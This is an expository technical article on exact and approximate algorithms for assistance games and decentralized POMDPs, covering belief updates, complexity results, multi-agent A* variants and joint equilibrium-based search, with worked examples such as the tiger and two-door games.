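# Algorithms for solving assistance games and decentralized POMDPs at scale

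## The problem a solver is given

An assistance game is a mathematical model of one agent helping another. Two players, a human and an assistant, act in the same environment and earn the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that the human knows and the assistant does not, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the human's behaviour while helping. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the model as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of making an autonomous system act in line with the values of the people around it. The paper's title, shortened to CIRL, is still a common name for the assistance game.

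A cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato) and cannot tell the assistant which. At every step each player prepares one unit of some ingredient, or nothing, and both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right meal. Both recipes need bread and meat, so the assistant can start preparing those before it knows which meal the human wants, and the ingredients the human prepares in the meantime are evidence about the recipe.

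Solving an assistance game means computing how the players should act. Assistance games are a special case of decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), which researchers developed for teams of robots, sensor networks and packet routing. General Dec-POMDPs can be solved exactly only when the problem is small.

### One agent that cannot see the state

Solvers for two agents reuse most of the methods developed for one. A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that sees the state of its environment, chooses an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see the state. Instead, after it takes an action $a$ from a set $A$ and reaches state $s'$, it receives an observation $o$ from a set $O$ with probability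 $P(o \mid a, s')$. It tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a horizon of $T$ decision steps, or over an unlimited horizon with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ that shrinks later rewards.

Everything the agent has seen fits into its belief $b$, a probability distribution over the hidden state. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after action $a$ and observation $o$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

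The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. Once the agent has updated its belief, it can forget the observations, because nothing about the past beyond that belief helps to predict the future. For example, suppose a listener starts at even odds on whether a tiger is behind the left or the right door and hears correctly 85% of the time. One growl from the left moves the belief in "left" to 0.85, and a second moves it to 0.97. A growl from the left followed by one from the right returns it to 0.5.

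A plan for a POMDP consists of an action $a$ now and, for each observation $o$ that may follow, a further plan $\sigma_o$. The α-vector of a plan $\sigma$ lists what the plan is worth from each hidden state:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{o} P(s' \mid s,a)\, P(o \mid a,s')\, \alpha_{\sigma_o}(s')$$

Since the agent does not know $s$, it values each plan at the average $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_\sigma(s)$ and chooses the plan with the highest average. Suppose the agent has one decision remaining and a prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors. Opening the left door has the α-vector (1, 0), opening the right door has (0, 1), and a safe option that gives a reward of 0.6 either way has (0.6, 0.6). If the agent believes the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.7, the three options are worth 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6. The safe option is best only when that probability is between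 0.4 and 0.6. If its reward were 0.4, it would never be best, because one of the doors is always worth at least 0.5, so a solver could delete it without loss.

Value iteration for POMDPs repeats that deletion on a large scale. It works backward from the last step. At each step, it builds every plan that is one step longer from the plans that survived, computes the α-vectors, and deletes those that are not best at any belief. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, describe the test for deletion as a linear program that searches for a belief at which the vector beats all the others, and the vector can be deleted if no such belief exists.

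Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses simulation to grow a tree of possible futures from the present situation, instead of listing the plans. Each simulation starts at the root and runs down the tree. In a POMDP, it typically starts from a hidden state drawn at random from the current belief. At every node it takes the action with the highest score, commonly $\bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\ln N / n_a}$, where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average return of the action so far, $n_a$ the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ the number of visits to the node and $c$ a constant. The second term favours actions with few trials. When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the search adds a node, estimates the value from there with a simple default policy or a neural network, and updates the averages along the path. When the budget of simulations runs out, the agent plays the action with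 the most visits, observes what happens and searches again. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines MCTS with a neural network, and *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to assistance games. With a second player in the environment, a simulation also needs a rule for how that player acts, and the quality of that rule limits the quality of the search.

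### Several agents, one reward

In a Dec-POMDP, $n$ agents act at once. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by the number of agents, a finite set of states, a set of actions $A_i$ and of observations $O_i$ for each agent $i$, transition and observation probabilities, a reward function, a horizon and an initial distribution over states. At each step the agents' actions form a joint action, which moves the state and fixes a single reward $R(s, a)$ for the whole team. Each agent then receives only its own observation. It does not see what the others did or observed, and in the standard formulation it does not see the reward either, because the reward would give it extra information about the state. One computer with the complete model may plan for all the agents in advance, but during execution each agent has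 to choose its actions using only its own information.

Agent $i$ chooses actions based on its local history, the sequence of its own actions and observations. A policy maps local histories to actions, and a joint policy is one policy for each agent. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy in which all agents act deterministically, so randomizing over actions can't improve on the best deterministic joint policy. Under a deterministic policy, an agent can reconstruct its own actions from its observations, so the policy needs to refer only to the observations. A policy tree represents such a policy with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. The policy can also be split by time step into decision rules, where the decision rule for step $t$ maps the agent's private information at that step to an action.

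Trees do not work over an unlimited horizon, since they would have to be infinitely tall. The usual replacement is a finite-state controller, a policy with a fixed number of memory nodes. Each node prescribes an action, or a lottery over actions, and each observation determines which node the agent moves to next. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues point out that lotteries can help when memory is limited, because they let an agent escape harmful loops caused by forgetting. The infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can find the exact optimum in every case, but finite controllers can come within any chosen margin of it.

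The standard small benchmark is the decentralized tiger problem. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors, a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other, with equal chance. At each step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. Listening carries a small penalty. If both agents listen, each independently hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening the treasure's door brings a reward, which is larger if both agents open it together, and opening the tiger's door brings a heavy penalty, which is lighter if both open it together. As soon as either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again and both agents receive a meaningless observation that looks like any other, so an agent that was listening cannot tell that its earlier evidence is now worthless.

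With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, a tree of horizon $T$ has $1 + |O| + \dots + |O|^{T-1}$ nodes and an action to choose at each, so the number of trees per agent is

$$|A|^{\frac{|O|^T - 1}{|O| - 1}}$$

For the tiger problem, with three actions and two observations, this gives:

| Horizon | Policy trees per agent | Pairs of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
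| 4 | 14,348,907 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer that evaluated a billion policy pairs per second would finish horizon 4 in two and a half days and horizon 5 in about twelve trillion years. The number of hidden states hardly matters, because in brute-force search it affects only the time needed to evaluate each joint policy, which grows in proportion to the number of states.

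A single agent in a POMDP also has 14,348,907 trees to choose from at horizon 4, so the table alone does not explain why two agents are harder than one. The single agent can avoid comparing whole trees by working backwards and picking the best action separately at each history, given the belief there. With three actions and two observations, there are 259 histories of actions and observations up to the fourth decision, so the agent needs 777 comparisons instead of about fourteen million. This method does not work in a Dec-POMDP. The value of an action at one of agent 1's local histories depends on what agent 2 does at the same moment, which depends on agent 2's local history, which agent 1 does not know. A planner therefore cannot choose an action at one history without also choosing the other agent's actions at every history that could coincide with it.

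This dependence remains even when the agents share a reward. Suppose both agents in the tiger problem have listened twice and agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left both times. It is 97% sure where the tiger is, but only 70% sure that its partner has heard the same thing. With probability 25.5% the partner has heard the tiger once on each side and is back at even odds, and with probability about 4% it has heard the tiger on the right twice. Whether agent 1 should open the right-hand door now depends on which of these partners would open it too and which would keep listening, unable to detect that opening the door had reset the problem. The two agents want the same outcome but lack a common signal on which to act. If they could pool their observations freely, they would share one belief and could plan as a single agent in a POMDP.

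### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theory makes the gap between one agent and two precise. An MDP is solvable in polynomial time. A finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Known exact algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that this is unavoidable. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP, or nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. It is provably larger than the class of polynomial-time problems, so no polynomial-time algorithm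 can solve every such Dec-POMDP. Exact solution most likely takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, on the order of $2^{2^n}$, compared with $2^n$ for a POMDP.

Their proof starts from a tiling puzzle known to be NEXP-complete. Given some types of tile, rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and a number $n$ written in binary, the puzzle is to decide whether a legal tiling of an $n \times n$ grid exists. Because $n$ is in binary, a short description can specify an enormous grid. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a game for two agents. Over $4 \log n$ steps, chance selects two positions on the grid, bit by bit, and each agent sees only one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its own position. If the two positions are the same, the tiles must match; if they are neighbours, the tiles must obey the rules; and the top left corner must hold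 a prescribed tile. The team loses 1 if it violates any of these conditions and nothing otherwise. Neither agent knows which position the other has seen, so they can be certain of losing nothing only if both policies contain the same legal tiling of the whole grid. The agents have no conflict of interest, so all the hardness comes from making their policies fit together at every pair of local histories that chance may produce.

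Approximation does not make the problem easier in general, because finding a joint policy within a fixed error of the optimum is also NEXP-complete (Rabinovich and colleagues, 2003). Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) conclude in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* that no method that avoids doubly exponential time can guarantee a bound on its absolute error, assuming that EXP and NEXP differ, as is standard in complexity theory. The approximate solvers that handle long horizons and many agents therefore have no such guarantee on general problems, and it is difficult to judge how good their answers are without an exact solver's optimum for comparison.

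These results describe the worst case, and many problems are easier. In their experiments, Oliehoek and colleagues solve many benchmarks at horizons far longer than doubly exponential growth would suggest. Special structure can also lower the worst-case complexity. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, study problems such as two agents trying to meet on a grid, where each sees only its own position and neither can affect the other's movements. An agent's history then carries no information about its partner, so the best policy depends only on the agent's current position, and the complexity drops from NEXP to NP. Assistance games seldom have this structure, since the human and the assistant usually work on the same objects, but they have a different structure of their own.

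### The assistance game as a Dec-POMDP

Laidlaw and colleagues define an assistance game by a set of states $S$, action sets $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant, a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters and a discount factor. The reward parameter $\theta$ encodes the goal, such as a recipe in the cooking task or a set of tests that a finished program should pass. The game starts with an initial state and a $\theta$ drawn from a known distribution, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step both players act, both receive $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and the state changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$. The assistant's actions can be advice, as in De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, where the person remains the main decision maker.

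This game can be written as a Dec-POMDP whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, where $\theta$ never changes. The human observes $s$, $\theta$, and the assistant's last action. The assistant observes $s$ and the human's last action, so only the reward parameter $\theta$ is private. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) makes the same distinction by allowing both players to base their actions on the history but only the human's policy to depend on the reward function.

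Private information is far more lopsided here than in the tiger problem, where each agent gathers private evidence at every step. Only the human receives private information, and she receives it once. She also sees everything the assistant sees, so if she knows how it draws its conclusions, she can compute its belief about $\theta$ at any moment. So although an assistance game is a Dec-POMDP, it is not necessarily as hard as the hardest ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a POMDP in which each action includes a complete decision rule for the human, from goals to actions.

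Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the problem by letting the human's policy depend only on $(s, \theta)$, and they cite the original CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. That can hold only if $s$ records enough of the past. Suppose the human does best to signal her goal first and then get on with the work. If the visible state has not changed between these two steps, a policy that depends only on $(s, \theta)$ gives the same behavior at both. Malik and colleagues keep the general case, in which the human takes into account the assistant's belief and how her action will change it.

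### What counts as a solution

Papers that announce a solver for these games do not always compute the same thing. The most demanding target is the best joint policy, the pair $(\pi_H, \pi_R)$ with the highest expected return

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

among all pairs. The NEXP results concern this target. For an assistance game it presupposes that the human will play her part of the pair, which may call for a good deal of foresight on her side.

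An equilibrium is a weaker target. It is a joint policy that no single player can improve by changing only their own part, which is what control theorists call person-by-person optimality. Every best joint policy is an equilibrium, but the reverse fails, and a game of one move is enough to show it. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, use these shared rewards:

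| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −10 | 6 |

The best joint policy is for both agents to play b, which is worth 6. If both play a, the team gets 2, but if either agent then switched alone, the team would get −10. The pair is therefore stuck at a third of the value it could have, even though both agents see the whole table and have no reason to mistrust each other. An algorithm that guarantees an equilibrium rules out only improvements that one agent could make alone.

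The third target leaves the human's policy alone. Someone supplies a human model, a policy $\pi_H$ that stands in for the person, and the solver looks for a best response, the assistant policy with the highest return against it. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is an ordinary POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the assistance POMDP. The human becomes part of the environment. The hidden state is $(s, \theta)$, the actions are the assistant's, and the observations are the visible state and what the human does. If the human model depends only on $(s, \theta)$, Bayes' rule reduces to

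$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\, \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

because the transition probabilities are the same for every $\theta$ and cancel. Suppose that in the cooking task the human model reaches for bread first with probability 0.8 if she wants a sandwich and 0.3 if she wants soup. An assistant that starts at even odds and sees her take bread should now believe "sandwich" with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. A model that put both probabilities at 0.5 would teach the assistant nothing from the same gesture.

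Reducing a Dec-POMDP to a POMDP lowers the worst-case complexity from NEXP to PSPACE and allows the use of single-agent methods such as MCTS and deep reinforcement learning. The POMDP can still be very large. The Minecraft-based game on which Laidlaw and colleagues test their method has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and no computer can store a belief with one entry for each. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* studies a case that is simpler in another way, because the assistant can learn nothing about the goal until a certain time, when the human reveals all of it. The assistant's problem is again a POMDP, and until the goal is revealed, a good policy balances expected reward against keeping a range of possible goals achievable.

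The reduction does not optimize the human's side of the cooperation. A fixed human model does not adapt when the assistant changes its plans, so the best response to a clumsy model can be much worse than the best joint policy. The two policies may not even form an equilibrium, since the human might do better by changing hers. The assistant is also optimal only for the modeled human and may misread a real one.

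### The two-door game

A game small enough to work through by hand shows how solvers differ. A prize is behind one of two doors, left or right, with equal probability. Two agents each receive a private signal, "left" or "right", that is correct with probability 0.8, and the signals are independent given the prize's position. The agents cannot communicate. They each open one door simultaneously, and the team receives a reward of 1 if both open the prize door and 0 otherwise. Neither agent knows where the prize is, so this is a plain Dec-POMDP with a single decision per agent, not an assistance game.

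A decision rule assigns a door to each of the two signals, which leaves each agent with $2^2 = 4$ of them:

- open the door that the signal indicates;
- open the other door;
- open the left door whatever the signal;
- open the right door whatever the signal.

Two agents with four decision rules each have 16 joint policies between them.

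## Heuristic search over joint policies (multi-agent A*)

Sixteen joint policies are few enough to evaluate one by one, but the tiger problem at horizon 4 already has about 2 × 10¹⁴. An exact solver has to rule out most of these without evaluating them. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, rules out routes in this way. It always extends the partial route that looks best, and it drops any partial route that cannot beat a complete one it has already found. *MAA\** (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2012; conference version 2005) extended the method to joint policies. Its algorithm, multi-agent A* (MAA*), was the first heuristic search algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy for any finite-horizon Dec-POMDP.

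The search grows a tree. A node at depth $t$ is a partial joint policy $\varphi^t$, which fixes every agent's decision rules for the first $t$ steps and leaves the later ones open. Its score is

$$F(\varphi^t) = V(\varphi^t) + H(\varphi^t)$$

where $V$ is the exact expected reward over the first $t$ steps and $H$ is an estimate of what the best completion can earn in the remaining ones. The algorithm keeps a list of open nodes and repeats the following steps:

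1. Take the open node with the highest score.
2. Expand it by adding a decision rule for each agent for the next step. Each combination of rules is a child with its own score.
3. If a child is a complete joint policy, its score is its exact value. When it beats the best complete policy so far, record it and delete every open node that does not score higher.
4. Stop when no open node is left. The recorded policy is optimal.

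### Why the estimate must never be too low

Step 3 is safe only if $H$ is at least as large as the reward of the best completion. Otherwise, the step can delete the node that leads to the optimum. An overestimate wastes time, because the search expands a poor node only to find that its descendants score lower.

A simple way to get a safe estimate is to imagine that the agents receive extra information. They could always ignore it, so it cannot lower the best reward they can achieve. Szer and colleagues imagine that the agents learn the true state once they have carried out the partial policy:

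$$H(\varphi^t) = \sum_s P(s \mid \varphi^t)\, h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is at least the best reward the team can earn from a known state $s$ in the remaining steps. Agents that know the state can pick a different plan for each one, while real agents need one set of plans for all states, so the sum never underestimates what real agents can earn. It also takes little computation, because the solver computes one number per state and remaining horizon and reuses it throughout the tree.

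In the two-door game, agents who know where the prize is win every time, so this estimate is 1.0. A tighter estimate lets the agents pool their signals but not see the prize. The signals agree with probability 0.68, which includes a 0.64 probability that both are correct. They disagree with probability 0.32, and the agents then pick one door together and are right half the time, which adds 0.16 for a total of 0.80. The true optimum is 0.64, which the agents get by each following their own signal. The difference of 0.16 comes entirely from the cases where the signals disagree, because agents who can't pool their signals then open different doors and lose.

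In this small game, the search can fix agent 1's decision rule first and score each rule by assuming that agent 2 will know where the prize is. Following the signal then scores 0.8, always opening the left door 0.5, always opening the right door 0.5, and opening the door opposite to the signal 0.2. The search expands the first rule, finds that its best completion is worth 0.64, and prunes the other three rules because none can exceed 0.5. It has scored eight nodes without evaluating the other twelve joint policies. If a faulty estimate had given 0.45 to following the signal, the search would have started with the left door, found a complete policy worth 0.5 (both agents always open the left door), deleted the node with the faulty score, and returned 0.5 as the optimum.

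### What a tighter estimate costs

Szer and colleagues describe three estimates. Revealing the state at every step leaves an MDP, which is easy to solve. Pooling all observations leaves a POMDP, which gives a tighter estimate but is much harder to solve. The tightest estimate comes from revealing the state just once, then running MAA* recursively on the shorter Dec-POMDP that remains, starting from each possible state.

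The differences can be large. In the tiger problem at horizon 10, the best joint policy is worth 15.2. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) computes a value of 60.5 for agents that pool every observation. Agents that see the tiger can earn 200. An assistance game would have a similar problem, since revealing the state would tell the assistant the goal. The estimate rates two human actions equally if they lead to the same states, even when only one of them conveys what the human wants.

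In the experiments of Szer and colleagues, the tighter recursive estimate gave limited savings over the MDP estimate. For the tiger problem at horizon 4, MAA* evaluated 944,512,102 pairs of policies with the MDP estimate and 879,601,444 with the recursive one. On a problem in which two senders share a network channel and must avoid collisions, the recursive estimate halved the count, from 33.6 million to 16.8 million. The runs at horizon 4 took up to several hours, and much of that time can go into proving that a policy is optimal after the search has found it. On the channel problem, the search found the optimal policy after a few minutes but needed much longer to prove it optimal.

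The main obstacle is the number of children per node. With $n$ agents, a node at depth $t$ has $|A|^{n|O|^t}$ children. In the tiger problem, that is 9 at the root, then 81, 6,561 and 43,046,721 at depths 1 to 3. The 944 million evaluations at horizon 4 roughly equal the number of children of only 22 of the 4.8 million three-step joint policies. At horizon 5, a single four-step joint policy has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ children, so the search could not list them all even if it always chose the right node to expand.

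### Fewer histories and smaller decisions

The number of joint decision rules grows exponentially with the number of histories each agent can have, so clustering reduces it by merging equivalent histories. Two local histories of an agent are equivalent if they lead to the same probability distribution over the hidden state and the other agents' histories. Any given action has the same value after either history, so the agent can treat them as one without losing value. In the tiger problem, an agent that has listened three times has eight possible histories, but only the number of growls from the left matters, which leaves four clusters. This cuts the number of joint decision rules for the fourth step from 43,046,721 to 6,561. Equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same observation follows both, so a solver can build the clusters step by step without listing every history. GMAA*-ICE,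 the solver in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs*, combines this clustering with a search that generates children only as needed.

The grid-meeting problem is an extreme case because all histories that end in the same position merge. Dibangoye and colleagues developed a heuristic search that uses this property and solved problems with up to ten agents.

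*Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\*, for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) presents RS-MAA*, which chooses one action for one agent after one history (or cluster) at a time, rather than all agents' decision rules for a step at once. It scores each choice before moving on to the next history. The number of children per node stays constant however long the horizon is, as Koops (2025) notes in a master's thesis. In the tiger problem without clustering, the fourth step becomes 16 levels with three children per node, so following one path through it generates 48 nodes instead of 43 million. The number of complete policies is unchanged, but a bad choice for one history can sharply lower a node's score before the search has considered the other histories.

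The quality of the estimate matters more when there are so many small decisions to score. RS-MAA* uses a recursive estimate that reveals the agents' joint observations only once and then runs the same search on the shorter problem that remains. It computes these estimates when a node needs them and stores them for reuse. It can also stop each computation after a set number of expansions, typically 200, and use the highest score among the open nodes, which is always an upper bound on the optimum.

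On the tiger problem, in the tests of Al-Husseini and colleagues, RS-MAA* found the optimum in one second at horizon 8, six seconds at horizon 9 and 271 seconds at horizon 10. On BoxPushing, where two robots move boxes and must work together to move the large one, it solved horizon 4 in 18 seconds but ran out of memory (16 gigabytes) at horizon 5. On Recycling, where two robots collect cans, it took only 40 seconds at horizon 1,000 to compute an upper bound of 3,078.02, which equals the value of a known policy. The algorithm can handle long horizons when clustering merges nearly all histories, as it does on Recycling. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) counted how many histories of three observations an agent had to tell apart under a good policy, and found 30 on BoxPushing, 8 on the tiger problem and 2 on Recycling.

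### Long horizons without a guarantee of optimality

For problems where histories do not merge, the 2024 paper presents two algorithms that bound the optimal value instead of guaranteeing an optimal policy. PF-MAA* searches for a good joint policy, whose value is a lower bound, and TR-MAA* computes an upper bound. No joint policy can beat the one PF-MAA* finds by more than the difference between the bounds.

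PF-MAA* searches only sliding-window policies, in which each agent acts on only its last $k$ observations. With two possible observations and $k = 3$, an agent never has more than eight cases to distinguish, whatever the horizon. The solver also clusters equivalent windows without lowering the value of the best sliding-window policy, although that policy may be worse than the best policy with unrestricted memory.

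PF-MAA* then prunes the search tree by progress. Shallow nodes tend to have inflated scores because more of their score is optimistic estimate rather than reward the policy actually earns. An ordinary search therefore keeps returning to them and never reaches a complete policy. PF-MAA* gives each partial policy a progress number that rises as the policy fixes more steps and more histories, with likely histories counting for more. It discards any policy whose progress has fallen behind the number of expansions so far. With a budget of $L$ expansions per step and horizon $h$, it always returns a complete policy within $h \cdot L$ expansions, which is one million for $h$ = 100 and $L$ = 10,000. Since the search no longer proves optimality, its estimate can be loose, provided that it ranks good policies above bad ones. The version that works on most problems plans one or two steps ahead as a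 Dec-POMDP and then assumes that the agents see the state.

For the upper bound, TR-MAA* reveals the state every three or five steps. The agents must still act on separate information between revelations. Because each stretch between revelations starts from a known state, the solver handles one short problem per state and remaining horizon, rather than a set of possible beliefs that grows exponentially with the horizon.

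The table compares the values of the best PF-MAA* policies with the best upper bounds known to Koops and colleagues. The gap is the difference between the two, as a percentage of the bound. Grid and Grid3x3 are navigation problems, and in Mars two rovers carry out experiments at several sites. On Mars, PF-MAA* did best when it also merged unlikely histories that were not strictly equivalent, and the table gives those results.

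| Problem | Horizon | Value of policy | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid3x3 | 100 | 94.35 | 94.38 | 0.03% |
| BoxPushing | 50 | 1,209.8 | 1,218.4 | 0.7% |
| BoxPushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars | 50 | 125.8 | 132.8 | 5.3% |
| Mars | 100 | 244.0 | 265.7 | 8.2% |
| Grid | 20 | 14.69 | 17.13 | 14.2% |
| Grid | 50 | 37.46 | 47.21 | 20.7% |
| Tiger | 50 | 81.0 | 101.3 | 20.0% |
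| Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17.2% |

Upper bounds help in judging how much an improvement matters. In BoxPushing at horizon 100, the best earlier policy, found by a genetic algorithm, was worth 2,420.3. An improvement of 13 is small relative to that value, but it closes two fifths of the gap to the upper bound. Bounds can also expose errors. At horizon 10, PF-MAA* found a BoxPushing policy worth 224.28, which exceeds the upper bound of 223.75 given by a competing solver, FB-HSVI.

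A wide gap can mean a poor policy, a loose bound, or both. On Mars and Grid the policy is at least partly responsible, because other solvers have found better ones (249.9 on Mars at horizon 100 and 40.49 on Grid at horizon 50). Koops and colleagues explain that good long-run behaviour on Grid requires actions that look bad in the short run, which a search with such a short look-ahead tends to miss. On the tiger problem, windows of four observations allow better policies at horizon 50, but the search space is then too large for PF-MAA* to find them. Periodically revealing the state also gives a loose bound there, 436.7 at horizon 100, because it reveals the tiger's position, which the agents otherwise struggle to learn. The figure of 206.4 in the table comes from RS-MAA*, with its recursive estimates cut short.

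No agent in the paper's nine benchmarks has more than nine possible observations. The assistant in an assistance game observes the entire visible state and the human's action at every step, so even a window of three observations could have far more possible values than these solvers have handled.

### Agents that can sometimes communicate

Al-Husseini and colleagues extended RS-MAA* to teams with intermittent communication, such as aircraft and boats that evacuate patients while an opponent jams their signals. In their semi-decentralized model, the probability of a connection can depend on the state and the agents' actions. Connected agents share their histories through a common memory and choose a joint action, while the others act on their own information. The model includes the ordinary Dec-POMDP as a special case and, like the Dec-POMDP, is NEXP-complete. Their exact solver, RS-SDA*,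 plans for connected agents by working backwards over their shared beliefs and uses small-step search for the rest.

| Problem | Horizon | Never connected | Sometimes connected | Always connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| FireFighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| BoxPushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Occasional contact can make a problem easier to solve as well as more rewarding. On the tiger problem at horizon 10, it cut the solving time from 271 seconds to less than a second. But on the evacuation problem at horizon 8, the solver ran out of memory with occasional contact, while it solved the fully decentralized version in 156 seconds. Where agents can connect also matters. In the Mars problem at horizon 6, a beacon at the drilling sites raised the optimum from 18.62 to 20.06, almost the value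 of permanent contact. A beacon at the survey sites did not raise the optimum and increased the solving time from 4 seconds to 143.

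## Improving one agent's policy at a time (joint equilibrium-based search)

Heuristic search is expensive because it has to fit the agents' decision rules together at every step. A cheaper method changes one agent's policy while the others stay as they are. Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced it in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003) as joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP). It has four steps:

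1. Give every agent a starting policy, for example a random one.
2. Choose one agent and hold the policies of all the others fixed.
3. Compute the chosen agent's best response, and adopt it if the team earns more with it.
4. Go on to the next agent, and stop when a full round brings no improvement.

Step 3 is much easier than the original problem because, once agent 2's policy is fixed, agent 1 can plan backwards from the last time step, as a single agent in a POMDP would.

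### The problem one agent faces

With agent 2's policy fixed, agent 1 still does not know the state $s$. It also does not know what agent 2 remembers, and that memory determines what agent 2 will do. Both therefore belong in the hidden state. Let $m$ be agent 2's memory, $\psi(m)$ the action it prescribes, and $\eta(m, o_2)$ the new memory after observation $o_2$. When agent 1 takes action $a_1$, four things happen:

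1. Agent 2 takes the action $a_2 = \psi(m)$, and the team earns $R(s, a_1, a_2)$.
2. The state changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$.
3. The agents receive observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ with probability $P(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2, s')$.
4. Agent 2's memory becomes $m' = \eta(m, o_2)$.

Agent 1 sees only $o_1$, so it has to add up all the observations $o_2$ that could have produced $m'$:

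$$P(s', m', o_1 \mid s, m, a_1) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2) \sum_{o_2:\, \eta(m, o_2) = m'} P(o_1, o_2 \mid a_1, a_2, s')$$

Bayes' rule then gives its new belief:

$$b'(s', m') \propto \sum_{s, m} b(s, m)\, P(s', m', o_1 \mid s, m, a_1)$$

This is a POMDP for agent 1 alone, called the best-response POMDP. In the tiger problem, agent 1's belief is a joint distribution over the tiger's position and the partner's observations.

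In a standard POMDP, the observation depends only on the action and the new hidden state, but here $o_1$ can also depend on the old memory $m$, because the two agents' observations may be correlated. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) solves this by adding agent 1's latest observation to the hidden state.

In the original JESP, $m$ is agent 2's whole observation history, so the number of hidden states grows exponentially with time. The tiger problem has 16 hidden states at the fourth decision (two tiger positions times eight histories) and more than a million at the twentieth.

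### Why the search stops, and where

The team's value never falls during the search. Agent 1's present policy $\pi_1$ is one of the candidates among which the best response $\pi_1'$ is the maximum, so

$$J(\pi_1', \pi_2) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_2) \geq J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

The search must also end, because a finite-horizon problem has finitely many deterministic policy trees and each accepted change strictly raises the value, so no joint policy can repeat. When it ends, no agent can improve its policy against the others' final policies. Each policy is therefore a best response to the others, and the joint policy is an equilibrium.

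This equilibrium can be poor, as the two-door game shows. The table gives the team's probability of winning for each pair of decision rules.

| Agent 1's rule | Agent 2 follows its signal | Agent 2 opens the other door | Agent 2 always opens left | Agent 2 always opens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Open the other door | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
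| Always open left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always open right | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

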